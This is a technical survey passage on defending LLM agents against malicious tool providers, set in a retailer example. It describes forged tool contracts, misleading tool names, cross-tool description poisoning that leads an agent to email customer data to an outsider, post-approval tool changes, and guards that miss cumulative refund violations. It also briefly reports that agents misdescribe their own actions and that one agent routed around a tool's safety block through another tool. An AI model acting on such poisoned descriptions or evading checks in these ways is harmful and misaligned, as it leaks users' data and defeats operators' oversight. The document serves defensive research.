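Here $d_i$ is the tool's description and $c_i$ is the cost of using it. The preconditions $R_i$ are the facts that must hold before the tool can run, and the effects $E_i$ are the facts it establishes. The risk label $\rho_i$ is low, medium or high, and $\alpha_i$ lists the authorizations the tool requires. The tool can run when $R_i \subseteq s_t$, where $s_t$ is the set of facts established so far. It counts as authorized when $\rho_i$ is low or $\alpha_i \subseteq s_t$.

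The gate searches for the sequence of tools with the lowest total weight that leads from $s_t$ to the user's goal, adding a penalty for risky tools that lack authorization. It then gives the model the first tool in the sequence, unless that tool is high-risk and unauthorized. In that case, the gate instead offers a low-risk tool that can establish the missing authorization.

Suppose provider B also offers a tool that sends a customer's record to an outside courier. When a customer asks where her parcel is, the tracker answers her in one step and the record-sharing tool contributes nothing, so the gate hides it from the model. But provider B could declare that the record-sharing tool is low-risk, can run immediately and finds the parcel at a lower cost than the tracker. The gate would then offer it to the model. An attacker who corrupts a contract this way changes the gate's decision without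 having to persuade the model of anything.

#### The proposed repair

Iyer and Babu's repair, ContractGuard, processes the contracts before the gate reads them. It has three layers:

- **Signed provenance.** ContractGuard accepts a contract only if a trusted party has signed it. Otherwise it substitutes a trusted reference copy, or drops the tool if no such copy exists.
- **Contract attestation.** ContractGuard compares the preconditions, effects, risk label and authorization requirements with the reference copy, and restores any field that differs.
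- **Run-time effect verification.** After the tool runs, ContractGuard compares its output with the declared effects. It discards any undeclared effect before the gate can treat it as an established fact.

The researchers tested these layers on a simulated registry of 100 tools, eight of which were high-risk targets. The simulated agent obeyed every planted instruction that named a tool it could see. The table shows the injection success rate, which is the share of trials in which the agent called the target. Each column adds one layer to those before it.

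| What the attacker falsifies | No repair | Signatures | Attestation | Run-time check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preconditions, effects and risk label, without a trusted signature | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| An authorization that a trusted-signed tool claims it can grant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The tool's actual output, while the contract stays clean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
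| Both the claimed authorization and the actual output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The risk label alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The authorization requirement alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The false risk label failed because the gate first checks whether a tool helps to reach the goal and hides any tool that doesn't, whatever its label. In a separate test that changed one part of the contract at a time, falsifying the risk label alone succeeded in 25% of trials. The results probably differ because a false label can work if the tool is already on the path with the lowest total penalty. Changing the preconditions and effects together succeeded every time. Raising the gate's penalty for risk, even to 50 times its usual setting, did not stop the attack.

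This result should not reassure anyone whose guard works differently. A host that skips confirmation for any tool labeled read-only does not first check whether the tool serves the task, so an attacker may need only a false label.

#### How far the measurements go

Iyer and Babu also simulated an attacker who had full knowledge of the defence and searched 256 combinations of changes for each target. With no more than the first two layers in place, the attacker succeeded against seven of the eight targets. The eighth was a transfer tool that the agent could legitimately get authorization to use, so the researchers did not count calls to it as attacks. With all three layers, no combination succeeded. The search had also exposed a flaw in an earlier version of ContractGuard, which did not detect when an attacker kept a trusted signature but emptied a tool's list of required authorizations.

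Six real models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon Nova Premier, gave the same results as the simulated agent. Without the repair, every model called the target in all 24 trials with forged preconditions and effects, but none did with all three layers in place. The uniform failure is less surprising given that the gate exposes only the next tool on the path, which left the models little else to choose. On unforged contracts, ContractGuard dropped no tools and left task completion at 100%, though the simulation did not measure the time signing and checking would take.

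The guarantee depends on the reference copies. If an attacker replaces them, ContractGuard will restore each contract to the attacker's values. A signature shows only who vouched for a contract, so someone must still establish that the original was true. The run-time check acts after the tool has executed, so it can stop a false authorization from enabling later calls, but it can't recall an email or reverse a payment. For irreversible actions, Iyer and Babu recommend adding an earlier control, such as a dry run, a sandbox or human confirmation.

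### Names that sound dangerous

A declared property influences a guard through a rule someone has written, but a name can influence an LLM without one. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, renamed tools in three existing security tests and kept the tasks, harmful actions and scoring rules the same. They ran 28,904 trials.

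Agent Security Bench gives the agent access to a malicious tool and an injected instruction to use it. Many of these tools have names that reveal their purpose, so the researchers gave 32 of the 36 malicious tools neutral names, such as changing `DNSPoisoning` to `DNSConfiguration`. MCPTox hides a malicious instruction in a tool's description. Most of its tool names were already neutral, so the researchers replaced them with threatening ones.

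| Benchmark and change | Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Security Bench, threatening names to neutral | GPT-5-mini | 36.67% | 48.34% |
| Agent Security Bench, threatening names to neutral | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.85% | 34.06% |
| MCPTox, neutral names to threatening | GPT-5-mini | 32.02% | 21.02% |
| MCPTox, neutral names to threatening | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.03% | 4.92% |

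In the first two rows, an attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the malicious tool and never refuses. The increase was about as large when the researchers also counted runs that included a refusal. Changing only a name's punctuation or capitals had no clear effect on Agent Security Bench, and neither did rewriting only the descriptions.

The MCPTox results only partly support the idea that the models recognise threatening words. The original tool names were short words such as `fish` and `stone`, while the threatening replacements were longer and had several parts. GPT-5-mini's attack success rate fell by 11 percentage points with the threatening names and by 8.54 points with harmless names of the same length and form. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate hardly changed with the harmless names, but its rates were too low to settle the question.

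On a third benchmark, AgentDojo, attackers have no malicious tool of their own and try to misuse ordinary ones. Adding threatening words to the name and description of the tool an attack required changed the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini by only 0.5 points, but it lowered the agent's performance on legitimate tasks that needed the tool by 5.36 points.

An attacker can easily give a malicious tool a harmless name. In Agent Security Bench, 29 of the 36 malicious tools had names containing a word from the researchers' list of threatening terms, and few real attackers would choose such names. The original scores therefore probably make these two models look safer than they would be against an attacker who chose the name carefully. Both models are small, and larger ones may respond differently.

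### Names as a shortcut for guards

A related problem arises when a tool name almost always appears with the same label in a classifier's training data. The classifier can then score well by memorizing names, without learning to judge whether a call is appropriate.

In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) looked for such shortcuts in AgentDojo-Traj, a dataset of 1,220 agent steps that others had labelled safe or unsafe. Of its 51 tool names, 40 appeared with only one label, and these accounted for 776 of the steps. They then built a deliberately crude predictor that returns the label a tool's name had most often in the training data, or the most common label overall if the name didn't appear there.

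They scored the predictor with $F_1$, which combines the share of flagged steps that are really unsafe (precision, $P$) with the share of unsafe steps that the predictor flags (recall, $R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The predictor scored 0.901 when the training and test data covered the same four task areas. A developer who saw only that score might think the predictor was a good guard, although it ignores the user's request, the arguments and all earlier steps. When the researchers trained it on three areas and tested it on the fourth, the score fell to 0.495. Only 17.3% of the steps used a tool that also appeared in another area, so most steps in the test used a tool name that was missing from the training data. A developer can test a real guard the same way by holding back whole task areas, with their tools, until the final evaluation.

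The lookup result shows that a shortcut is available, but not that real guards use it. To test this, Demirkiran and Ernstberger selected 64 steps, half of them safe, and replaced each tool name with a meaningless code, leaving the arguments and the rest of the description unchanged. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the guard, blocked every unsafe call both before and after the change, but the share of safe calls it blocked rose from about 53% to about 76%. Its blocking rate over all 64 steps rose by 11.46 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna's rose by only 1.04 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

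So the effect depends on the guard, and in this test it led to unnecessary blocking instead of missed attacks. But a meaningless code doesn't make a tool seem safe, and the experiment didn't include a dangerous tool with a reassuring name, which is what an attacker would choose.

Another comparison in the paper suggests that guards use more than tool names. The researchers found 16 groups of steps in a second dataset, AgentHarm-Traj, where the same tool name and arguments appeared in both safe and unsafe situations. TS-Guard, a model trained to check tool calls, gave the unsafe steps an average risk score of 0.922 and the safe ones 0.413. The name can't explain that difference, since it was the same within each group. A benchmark with many such groups would test a guard much better than one where the name is almost enough to tell safe steps from unsafe ones.

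### Descriptions that steer the use of other tools

An attacker can also use a false description of one tool to make the model misuse another tool that is accurately labeled. This is called cross-tool description poisoning. For example, provider B might write in its parcel tracker's description that the agent must email the customer's details to an outside address before it checks a delivery. The agent then calls provider A's email tool, which has an accurate name, description and annotations. The agent may never call the tracker, so a guard that examines only the tools in use would miss the false description.

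*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called Tool-Guard, which is based on isolated planning. Before a call runs, an LLM checks whether it fits the user's task and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. The LLM doesn't see the tool descriptions during these checks, so a poisoned description cannot directly influence them. If a call fails a check, Tool-Guard puts the tool on a separate list and asks the model to plan again, once with the tools on that list and once with all the others. The email tool and the tracker would then be on different lists, and the model would no longer read the tracker's description when deciding whether to send an email.

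On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Tool-Guard reduced the attack success rate from 10.31% to 0%. In the strongest test, the attacker knew how the defence worked and used an automated method to revise the tool descriptions. This raised the success rate to 15.45% without the defence, but only to 2.06% with it. With Tool-Guard, tasks used about 1.4 times as many tokens and took about 3.7 times as long.

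Most of the protection seems to come from the checks. In a test with GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 2.06% both for the full defence and for the checks alone. But without isolated planning, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 72.16% to 55.67%. Separating the tools lets the agent continue working after a check rejects a call. The attacks in these tests changed only the tools' descriptions, so the results do not cover a provider that also returns false data for the checks to read.

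Scanning tool descriptions for suspicious phrases is unlikely to be enough. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) found that attackers can use an LLM to refine a deceptive description until it attracts calls and still reads like an ordinary one.

### Changes after approval

Even a careful review of a definition covers the tool only as it was at the time. Suppose the retailer reads provider B's definitions, finds them accurate and sets the host to approve the parcel tracker automatically. A month later, provider B changes the tracker but keeps its name. The guard allows the call because it contains the approved name, although nobody has approved the new version.

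MCP allows tool definitions to change after approval, and many changes are harmless, such as a corrected description or a new argument for an added feature. Under the June 2025 version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a server that has declared support for change notifications should send one when its list of tools changes. This helps an honest provider keep hosts up to date, but it offers little protection against a malicious one, which can leave the feature undeclared or not send the notice. A notice is also not a new approval, because the host might fetch the revised definition and give it to the model without showing anyone what changed.

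For instance, the new definition's input schema might require the customer's home address as well as the parcel number, and the model would probably supply it. If the guard stored its approval under the tool's name alone, it would apply the old decision to a call that now sends more personal data. Reading the current annotations before each call wouldn't solve this, because provider B can still declare the tool read-only. That might even be true, since a tool can receive an address without modifying anything.

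A provider can also change a tool's code without changing any part of its definition, so a reviewer or a guard has no new text to compare with the old. Dai and colleagues point out that an attacker can update a previously harmless tool without explicitly notifying its users, and that the agent learns about a tool's execution only from the message the tool returns. Provider B's tracker could return the correct location of every parcel and still keep a copy of each address it received.

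Iyer and Babu's run-time check can catch such a change only if the undeclared effect appears in the tool's output. If provider B saved a copy of an address on its own server, the output would not show it.

The two kinds of change therefore need different defences. To catch a revised definition, a host can keep the approved text, or a hash of it, and ask for a new approval if the definition no longer matches. For a change in code on a remote server, the retailer has to rely on what it knows about provider B and on limiting the data and authority it gives the tool.

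## Tying each check to a trusted tool identity

Copied names and false labels both work because the guard chooses its rule by reading something that the attacker wrote. The retailer's guard, for example, has one rule for customer lookups, another for emails and a third for refunds. It decides which one to apply from an identifier, such as the tool's name. Let $k(c)$ be the identifier that the guard reads from a call $c$, and let $\pi(k)$ be the rule that the policy contains for an identifier $k$. The guard then applies the rule

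$$\pi(k(c))$$

An attacker who can choose $k(c)$ can therefore choose the rule. Tightening one rule doesn't help, because the attacker can pick another. For example, a $100 limit on refunds doesn't protect against a refund tool that the guard treats as a customer lookup.

The identifier must therefore come from a party that the attacker does not control. This is not sufficient, because a host can assign its own labels and still run the wrong tool, as Cursor did when it ignored its own prefixes. The identifier must also determine what executes. Let $r(k)$ be the tool that the retailer approved under the identifier $k$, and let $x(c)$ be the tool that actually runs. The guard's decision applies to the right tool only if

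$$x(c) = r(k(c))$$

Duplicate names, Cursor's dispatch fault and changes after approval all break this equation in different ways.

Anbiaee and colleagues measured how often models choose the wrong provider, and conclude that clients should not treat names, descriptions or schemas as security identities. They would add a verified provider to these attributes. They compare this to software packaging, where developers learned that a familiar package name was not enough and began tying packages to authenticated publishers and signatures.

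### The parts of the identifier

An identifier with four parts can meet both requirements:

$$\text{id} = (\text{provider},\ \text{name},\ \text{version},\ H(\text{definition}))$$

$H$ is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value. Changing even one character of the text produces a different value for all practical purposes. For this to work as a trusted identifier, five conditions must hold:

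- The host assigns the identifier, so neither the model nor a provider can write it.
- No two connected tools share an identifier, even if they are on different servers.
- The provider is a party whose identity the host has verified.
- The identifier changes whenever the tool's definition or version changes.
- The host checks the identifier again at dispatch, against the connection that will carry the call.

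The provider part has to come from the host's own records. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server reports its own name, but the MCP specification says this name may not be unique and clients should not rely on it to tell servers apart. The record should also distinguish between connections. If the retailer connects provider A's server twice, once for its British shop and once for its American one, both connections offer tools with the same names, versions and definitions. An identifier that included only the provider's name could not tell them apart.

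A tool's version is harder to obtain because an MCP tool definition has no field for it. The host can take it from the installed software package, a registry entry or a signed definition. A remote server's version number is only the provider's claim about what the server is running.

The hash should cover the complete definition, including the schemas and annotations. The same definition can arrive with its fields in a different order, so the host needs to put it into a standard form before hashing it. Otherwise, a harmless reordering would change the hash.

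### From installation to dispatch

The host has to do part of the work at each of four stages.

1. **Installation.** The host verifies who operates the server, for example through a domain, an account or a signing key, and creates its own record of the connection. Someone at the retailer reviews each tool definition. The host stores the approved text, its hash and its version, and the retailer writes a rule for the resulting identifier.
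2. **Listing.** Whenever the host fetches the server's tools, it calculates each hash again and compares it with the stored value. It gives unchanged tools to the model under unique labels and withholds new or changed ones until someone approves them.
3. **Checking.** The model's call contains one of the host's labels. The host looks the label up in its own table and passes the full identifier and the arguments to the guard. The guard blocks any call whose label is missing from the table, including a call to a tool that the user has since removed.
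4. **Dispatch.** The host selects the connection from the same record that supplied the identifier. It confirms that the provider and the definition are still the approved ones, and then sends the call.

When a server lists its tools, the host should compare each definition separately instead of hashing the whole list. The specification allows a server to return different tools depending on the caller's authorization, so a manager and a clerk could receive different lists even though no definition had changed.

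The guard and the software that executes the call must use the same parsed call at every stage. This matters even more now that Model Context Protocol requests carry the tool name in both a header and the message body.

A check at dispatch can miss a change to a tool if the host uses an outdated definition. A server can set how long clients may keep a copy of its tool list, and the specification's example allows five minutes. A host that relies on its stored copy would compare the old definition with itself and find no change. It can fetch the list again before a sensitive call, but the definition could still change in the short time between the fetch and the call. The call includes the tool's name and arguments but no hash or version of the definition, so even an honest server can't determine which definition the retailer approved.

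### When provider B copies the email tool

Provider A offers a tool named `send_email`, and the retailer's rule allows a call if the recipient is the customer who wrote in. Suppose provider B publishes a tool with the same name, description and schema. The table compares a guard that looks up the rule by name with one that uses the full identifier. In every case, the agent sends a proper reply to the right customer.

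| What happens | Guard keyed to the name | Guard keyed to the full identifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chooses provider A's tool, and the host runs it | Allows the call | Allows the call |
| The model chooses provider B's copy | Allows the call | Blocks it, because no rule covers provider B's tool |
| The model chooses provider A's tool, but the host selects provider B's connection | Allows the call | Allows the call, but the check at dispatch stops it |
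| Provider A changes its definition after approval | Allows the call | Holds it until someone approves the new definition |
| Provider A changes only its code | Allows the call | Allows the call |

In the second case, the guard keyed to the tool's name finds the right recipient in the arguments and allows the call. Provider B then receives the customer's address and the text of the message. If it also delivered the email, neither the customer nor the retailer would notice anything wrong.

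Provider B's definition is an exact copy of provider A's, so the hashes match and only the provider part of the identifier distinguishes the two tools. A guard that stored approved hashes without their providers would accept the copy. In the fourth case, the provider is the same and only the definition and its hash differ. In the last case, the code can change without changing any part of the identifier, so a guard can't rely on the identifier to detect the change.

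### Prefixes and refused duplicates

Each of the usual defences supplies some of these parts. The table shows which ones can tell two providers apart, detect a changed definition, or tie the approval to the code.

| Defence | Separates providers | Detects a changed definition | Ties approval to the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server prefix | Yes, if the host chooses the prefix and uses it at dispatch | No | No |
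| Refusal of duplicate names | No | No | No |
| Pinned hash | Only if stored with the provider | Yes | No |
| Signed definition | Yes, if the host knows each provider's key | Yes | No |
| Registry with verified names | Yes, for listed servers | Only by comparing versions | Only for packages the retailer runs itself |
| Description generated from code | No | Replaces the provider's description | Only for the version examined |

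A server prefix is the simplest of these, and the MCP specification recommends it for clients that combine tools from several servers. OpenAI's command-line coding agent, Codex CLI, uses a form of it. According to *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), developers merged a change that separates tools by server because users were connecting more servers and names were more likely to collide.

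Fenner, in *agent*, describes a change to Zed that prefixes each tool name with the server's name but leaves the provider's original name in the user interface. The model can then distinguish two tools named `send_email`, but a user supervising the agent may see the same name twice unless the interface also shows which server each tool belongs to.

Refusing duplicate names, as Pydantic AI does, prevents two tools from having the same name at the same time, but it does not establish which provider should have the name. If provider A's server is offline when the host starts, the host will accept provider B's tool with the same name because it finds no duplicate. A guard keyed to the name would then apply provider A's rule to provider B's tool.

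### Pinned hashes

Pinning a hash means storing the hash of an approved tool definition and refusing any later definition whose hash does not match. MCP does not do this on its own. Shen and colleagues point out that the protocol has no cryptographic integrity check for tool definitions, and that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested such a check against a real fault. Their framework, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds publicly reported incidents in which agents caused harm as offline simulations, then runs current models on the simulated tasks. Ordinary code checks the final state of each simulation for harm, because agents often describe their own actions wrongly.

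One of the 108 replications covers a vulnerability in Cursor that the security firm Check Point Research reported in 2025, in which an MCP tool changes after the user approves it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash of the tool's description that the software checked at each call.

The result of zero follows largely from how the check works, since any change to the description changes the hash. Statistically, 0 of 16 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The 15 harmful sessions are more informative, because they show that the models rarely avoided the changed tool on their own. Without the hash check, harm also occurred in 27 of 30 additional sessions with one model, GPT-5.6-luna.

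The check in this test hashed only the tool's description. A provider could change the input schema without changing that hash, so the host should hash the whole definition.

### Signed definitions

A pinned hash can detect a change, but it can't show who made it. Digital signatures can add that information. The provider signs a text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

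In *ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface), Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose adding signatures to MCP. The provider would sign a definition containing the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. Any change would require a new version with a new signature.

The host's client software verifies a definition when it first receives it and whenever it gets an update. It rejects the tool if the signature is invalid. Otherwise, it looks for an earlier approval and compares the two:

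- If there is no earlier approval, it asks the user to approve the tool.
- If the version is the same, it compares the hash of the content with the stored one. A difference suggests tampering, and the client asks the user to approve the tool again.
- If the version is newer, it also asks for a new approval.
- If the version is older, the host's policy decides whether to allow it, show a warning or block it.

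The client then stores the approved version, hash and permissions for the next comparison.

A cautious host should be stricter about changed content and older definitions. It could reject changed content under an old version number instead of letting the user approve it, since allowing approval undermines the rule that versions never change. Accepting an older definition is risky even with a valid signature, because it may bring back a problem the provider has fixed.

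Even with signing, provider B can copy the email tool and sign the copy with its own key. The signature would be valid and would correctly identify provider B. The retailer is protected only if its rule applies to provider A's tool and the host has a reliable record of which key belongs to provider A. An attacker who could replace that record would again control the identifier, just as an attacker who could replace the reference copies would defeat Iyer and Babu's repair for corrupted contracts.

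In a second version of ETDI, an identity provider, which is a service the host trusts to verify identities, confirms who published the tool. It issues a signed token for a specific tool, version and set of permissions. The provider can revoke the token after a compromise, so hosts don't each have to discover the problem themselves, but every host depends on the provider.

Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the design is feasible, but they did not measure how well it stops attacks or how much delay it adds. They acknowledge that providers and clients would both have to adopt it, and everyone involved would have to manage keys securely. For now, a retailer that accepted only signed definitions might have few tools to choose from.

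### Registries with verified names

A host needs a way to identify the provider behind a server. The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry, a public catalogue of servers, ties each server's name to an account or a domain. A publisher who signs in through GitHub can only use names that begin with `io.github.` followed by the name of the account or organization. A publisher who proves control of a domain uses the domain in reverse, such as `com.example`. Provider B therefore cannot publish a server under provider A's domain unless it gains control of that domain.

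Publishers also can't change the registry's information about a version after submitting it, so they have to submit a new version number to make changes. According to an MCP Registry FAQ, the registry automatically blocks names that closely resemble existing ones, or will soon. This would make it harder to register a lookalike. The registry is still in preview, and its maintainers say they may make incompatible changes or reset the data.

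Most hosts will get these records indirectly. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, hosts should read from other registries, such as marketplaces that copy entries from the official one. The retailer must trust the marketplace to preserve the verified name and version. If the marketplace shows only a short display title, the user does not see the information the official registry checked.

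For some software, a registry entry can also identify the code. Model Context Protocol's *package types* allows an entry to point to a container image, which bundles a program with the files it needs to run. The entry can refer to the image by a tag, such as `1.0.0`, or by a digest, which is a hash of the image's contents. A publisher can usually move a tag to a different image, but a changed image has a different digest. If the retailer runs provider A's email server on its own machines, it can pin the digest so that only the approved image starts.

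A verified name shows only that the publisher controlled an account or a domain. Anyone can register a domain, including one that looks like provider A's, so someone at the retailer still has to establish which domain provider A uses.

### Descriptions generated from code

The other defences keep the provider's description of a tool even if it is false. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes discarding that description and generating a new one from the tool's source code. This addresses false descriptions that a correct hash or signature would leave in place.

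The system, also called TRUSTDESC, works in three stages. It first finds the function that starts the tool and follows its calls to collect the relevant code. An LLM then removes code that the tool can never reach. In one Excel tool, for example, a function accepted optional style settings for charts, but no call ever supplied them. Without the removal step, even advanced LLMs wrongly said the tool could customize chart styles.

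In the second stage, an LLM writes a description from the remaining code. The provider may have put misleading text in the code too, so the system deletes all comments and cuts the names of functions and variables to 20 characters. Another LLM removes promotional words from those names. The third stage tests the description by giving an agent tasks that depend on its claims. The system deletes any claim that turns out to be false and revises the description.

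Ye and colleagues tested the system on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original tool descriptions. With the generated descriptions, it completed 87.7% on average across the four models that wrote them. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the descriptions, each one cost about $0.013 and took 26 seconds.

The generated descriptions sometimes included safeguards that the original ones omitted. One Excel tool blocked certain unsafe formulas, but its original description did not mention this. When an agent received an error from that tool, it wrote the same formula with a different tool without this restriction. The generated description included the restriction, which allowed the agent to reject the unsafe task before making any call.

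The researchers also collected seven published attacks that relied on malicious or exaggerated tool descriptions. None of the generated descriptions repeated the harmful wording. The researchers compared only the text and did not measure how an agent would behave with the generated descriptions.

In a harder test, an LLM attacker repeatedly renamed a tool's functions and variables to make it sound better than an equivalent tool. Over 15 rounds, the altered tool received between 44.7% and 67.4% of the calls, compared with about 50% expected under equal treatment, and its share showed no consistent upward trend. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, and it does suggest the attacker learned little from each round. But a real attacker could keep the names from the best round, and a 67.4% share would be a useful advantage if it held up in further tests.

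TRUSTDESC needs the source code, so it can't describe provider B's remote tracker. The researchers removed eight of the 20 servers they first sampled because those servers were remote or required paid accounts. They also assume that the code is not malicious and leave malicious code to malware scanners. The system also doesn't establish who provides a tool. If provider B copied the code and definition of provider A's email tool, the generated descriptions could be practically the same, and the retailer would still need the provider part of the identifier to tell the tools apart.

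### Safe providers and changing code

A valid signature doesn't show that a tool is safe. In another ROGUE-AI replication, the agent used a mail server that added a hidden recipient to its messages. GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through the server in all three main sessions and all 30 repeated ones. Wang and colleagues caution that such a case measures the server more than the model, since any email the agent sends counts as harm. The case is also difficult for a guard because the agent called the tool it meant to call, and the hidden recipient did not appear in the arguments.

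Remote code presents a similar difficulty. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the signed definition include a hash of the service's interface contract, which lists the requests the service accepts and the responses it gives. The hash changes if the provider adds a field, but not if the provider changes only what it does with the data.

The code can also change without the provider intending it. Shen and colleagues include cases where an attacker compromises a software library that a server depends on. Pinning a container's digest protects against this if the library is inside the image, but not against changes to an outside service that the program contacts while it runs.

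A server can ask for more data without changing a tool's schema. Under the current MCP specification, it can respond to a tool call with a request for additional input, and the client then repeats the call with the answers. Provider B could ask for the customer's home address this way without adding an address field to its tracker. The guard should therefore check the repeated call and its new data instead of relying on its decision about the first call.

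### The burden of repeated approvals

Strict hash checks trigger an approval request for every change, even a spelling correction. If the retailer connects 20 servers and each changes once a month, someone has to review about 20 updates a month. People who receive many harmless requests are likely to start approving them without reading them. Bhatt and colleagues recognise that designers of approval requests have to balance security with convenience, but they do not test how users respond.

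Approving small wording changes automatically would be risky because the model reads the description, and one new sentence can change how it uses that tool or another one. Small changes can also add up. Shen and colleagues describe a provider that moves gradually from harmless to malicious behaviour without any single update raising an alarm. A reviewer who only compares each version with the previous one may miss this, so the host should also show what has changed since the last full review.

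The host can reduce the pressure by showing the model the old, approved description until someone has reviewed the new one. This works if the old arguments are still valid, because the server receives only the name and arguments of the call. The retailer's agent can then keep tracking parcels during the review. But the host must not treat continued use of the old description as approval of the new code.

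### Harmful arguments to the right tool

An agent can still pass the wrong arguments to a correctly identified tool. The retailer's agent could refund the wrong order with provider A's approved refund tool, or write to the wrong customer with its email tool. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 72 incidents caused harm in real use, and in 23 of them the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, recipient or amount. A trusted identifier would probably not have prevented most of those 23.

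The MCP specification makes a related distinction for handles, which are references that a server returns for use in later calls, such as a shopping basket number. It says that a handle names something but does not grant permission to use it, and advises servers that authenticate their callers to check the caller's authorization on every call. Provider A should treat an order number the same way. The number identifies the order to refund, but anyone who knows it could put it in a call.

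## Permitted calls that add up to a forbidden result

The retailer's guard can use a trusted identifier to establish which tool will run, and it can check that a refund goes to the right order. Because each check covers only a single call, neither can detect that the agent has already paid the same customer several refunds, or that the file it is about to delete is the last copy. Multi-turn privilege escalation often depends on calls being checked one at a time.

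### Why the call alone is not enough

Let $a$ be a proposed call and $h$ the history before it, meaning the earlier messages, calls and results. A guard that receives only the call is a function $g(a)$, and a guard that also receives the history is a function $g(h, a)$. Let $P(h, a)$ be the correct answer under the retailer's policy. Suppose the same call is acceptable after one history and forbidden after another:

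$$P(h_1, a) = \text{Allow}, \qquad P(h_2, a) = \text{Block}$$

The guard $g(a)$ receives the same input in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Allowing the call is wrong after $h_2$, and blocking it is wrong after $h_1$. Using a more capable model or randomizing the decision doesn't help. A guard that allows the call with probability $p$ errs with probability $p$ after $h_2$ and $1 - p$ after $h_1$, so the two error rates always sum to 1.

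The guard could escalate every such call to a person. That avoids a wrong answer from the guard, but the person then has to review all the ordinary calls too, and also needs the history to decide.

This reasoning assumes that the call contains no reliable record of earlier calls. If the retailer added a parameter to the refund tool for the amount already refunded, the guard could check the total from the call alone. But the model fills in the parameters, so an attacker may have influenced that figure.

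A local violation is a call that the policy forbids whatever the history, such as a $150 refund under a fixed limit of $100. A cumulative violation is a call that the policy forbids given the actual history but would allow given some other history.

### Five refunds of $90

Suppose the retailer changes its policy. Each refund may now be at most $100, and all refunds to one customer may total at most $300, with no exceptions. A customer then asks for $90 back on each of five orders. If $r_n$ is the next refund and $S_{n-1}$ is the total already paid, the policy allows the refund only if

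$$r_n \le 100 \quad \text{and} \quad S_{n-1} + r_n \le 300$$

The guard $g(a)$ can check only the first condition. The table compares it with a guard that checks both.

| Refund | $g(a)$ | Total paid under $g(a)$ | $g(h, a)$ | Total paid under $g(h, a)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Allows | $90 | Allows | $90 |
| 2 | Allows | $180 | Allows | $180 |
| 3 | Allows | $270 | Allows | $270 |
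| 4 | Allows | $360 | Blocks | $270 |
| 5 | Allows | $450 | Blocks | $270 |

The fourth refund would bring the total to $360, so it is a cumulative violation. The agent could have made the same call first without breaking any rule. The customer may be honest, since five lamps could have arrived broken.

Lowering the limit on single refunds is a poor solution. To keep $n$ refunds within \$300, the limit would have to be $300/n$ dollars. For five refunds that is \$60, so the guard would block a customer who wanted only one justified refund of \$90. If customers can ask for any number of refunds, no limit above zero is low enough. A session counter that adds up the refunds paid so far catches the violation without blocking the single \$90 refund.

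Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a similar case in which a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90, each within the $100 limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. Kurady and colleagues point out that a total is useful only if the guard assigns each event to the right party. A customer with two accounts, for example, could collect up to $300 on each.

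### Exceptions removed one at a time

A total of refunds only grows, but in other workflows earlier steps can lower the number that a guard checks. Kurady and colleagues call one form of this "authority creep". In their example, an insurer processes applications in automated steps, and one application starts with four material exceptions, meaning significant problems with the information or departures from the insurer's guidelines. The insurer's policy requires escalation if an application has three or more.

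| Step | What it does | Exceptions left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | Flags an expired certificate, an address mismatch, an unclassified past loss and a discrepancy in floor area | 4 |
| Normalization | Resolves the address mismatch | 3 |
| Reconciliation | Removes the past loss as a duplicate of another claim | 2 |
| Classification | Judges the floor-area discrepancy too small to matter | 1 |
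| Routing | Compares one exception with the threshold of three and does not escalate | 1 |

Each step stays within its permissions, and none of the first four has authority to decide who reviews the application. No single removal would have prevented the review, because three of the four exceptions would have remained. By the time the routing step runs, however, the removals have together determined who reviews the application. This differs from escalation through delegation, in which one agent passes authority to another, because no step here receives a new permission.

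The result is a violation only if the policy, properly applied, would have kept at least three exceptions. Kurady and colleagues distinguish a judgment, which has several reasonable answers, from the correction of a plain error, such as deleting a record that a computer stored twice. If the address mismatch and the duplicate loss were both plain errors, the application never had more than two real exceptions, and the routing step correctly did not escalate it.

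As a remedy, Kurady and colleagues propose recounting the exceptions from the original evidence under the policy's own definition. This works only if the earlier steps mark the exceptions they remove instead of deleting them. If an LLM does the recount, it may repeat the judgments of the LLM that removed the exceptions and miss the error.

A guard may also check the right number too early. In another example, an insurer must refer any account with past losses above $250,000 to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds a claim of $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000, but no step repeats the check. The guard needs to check the total when the insurer commits to the quote.

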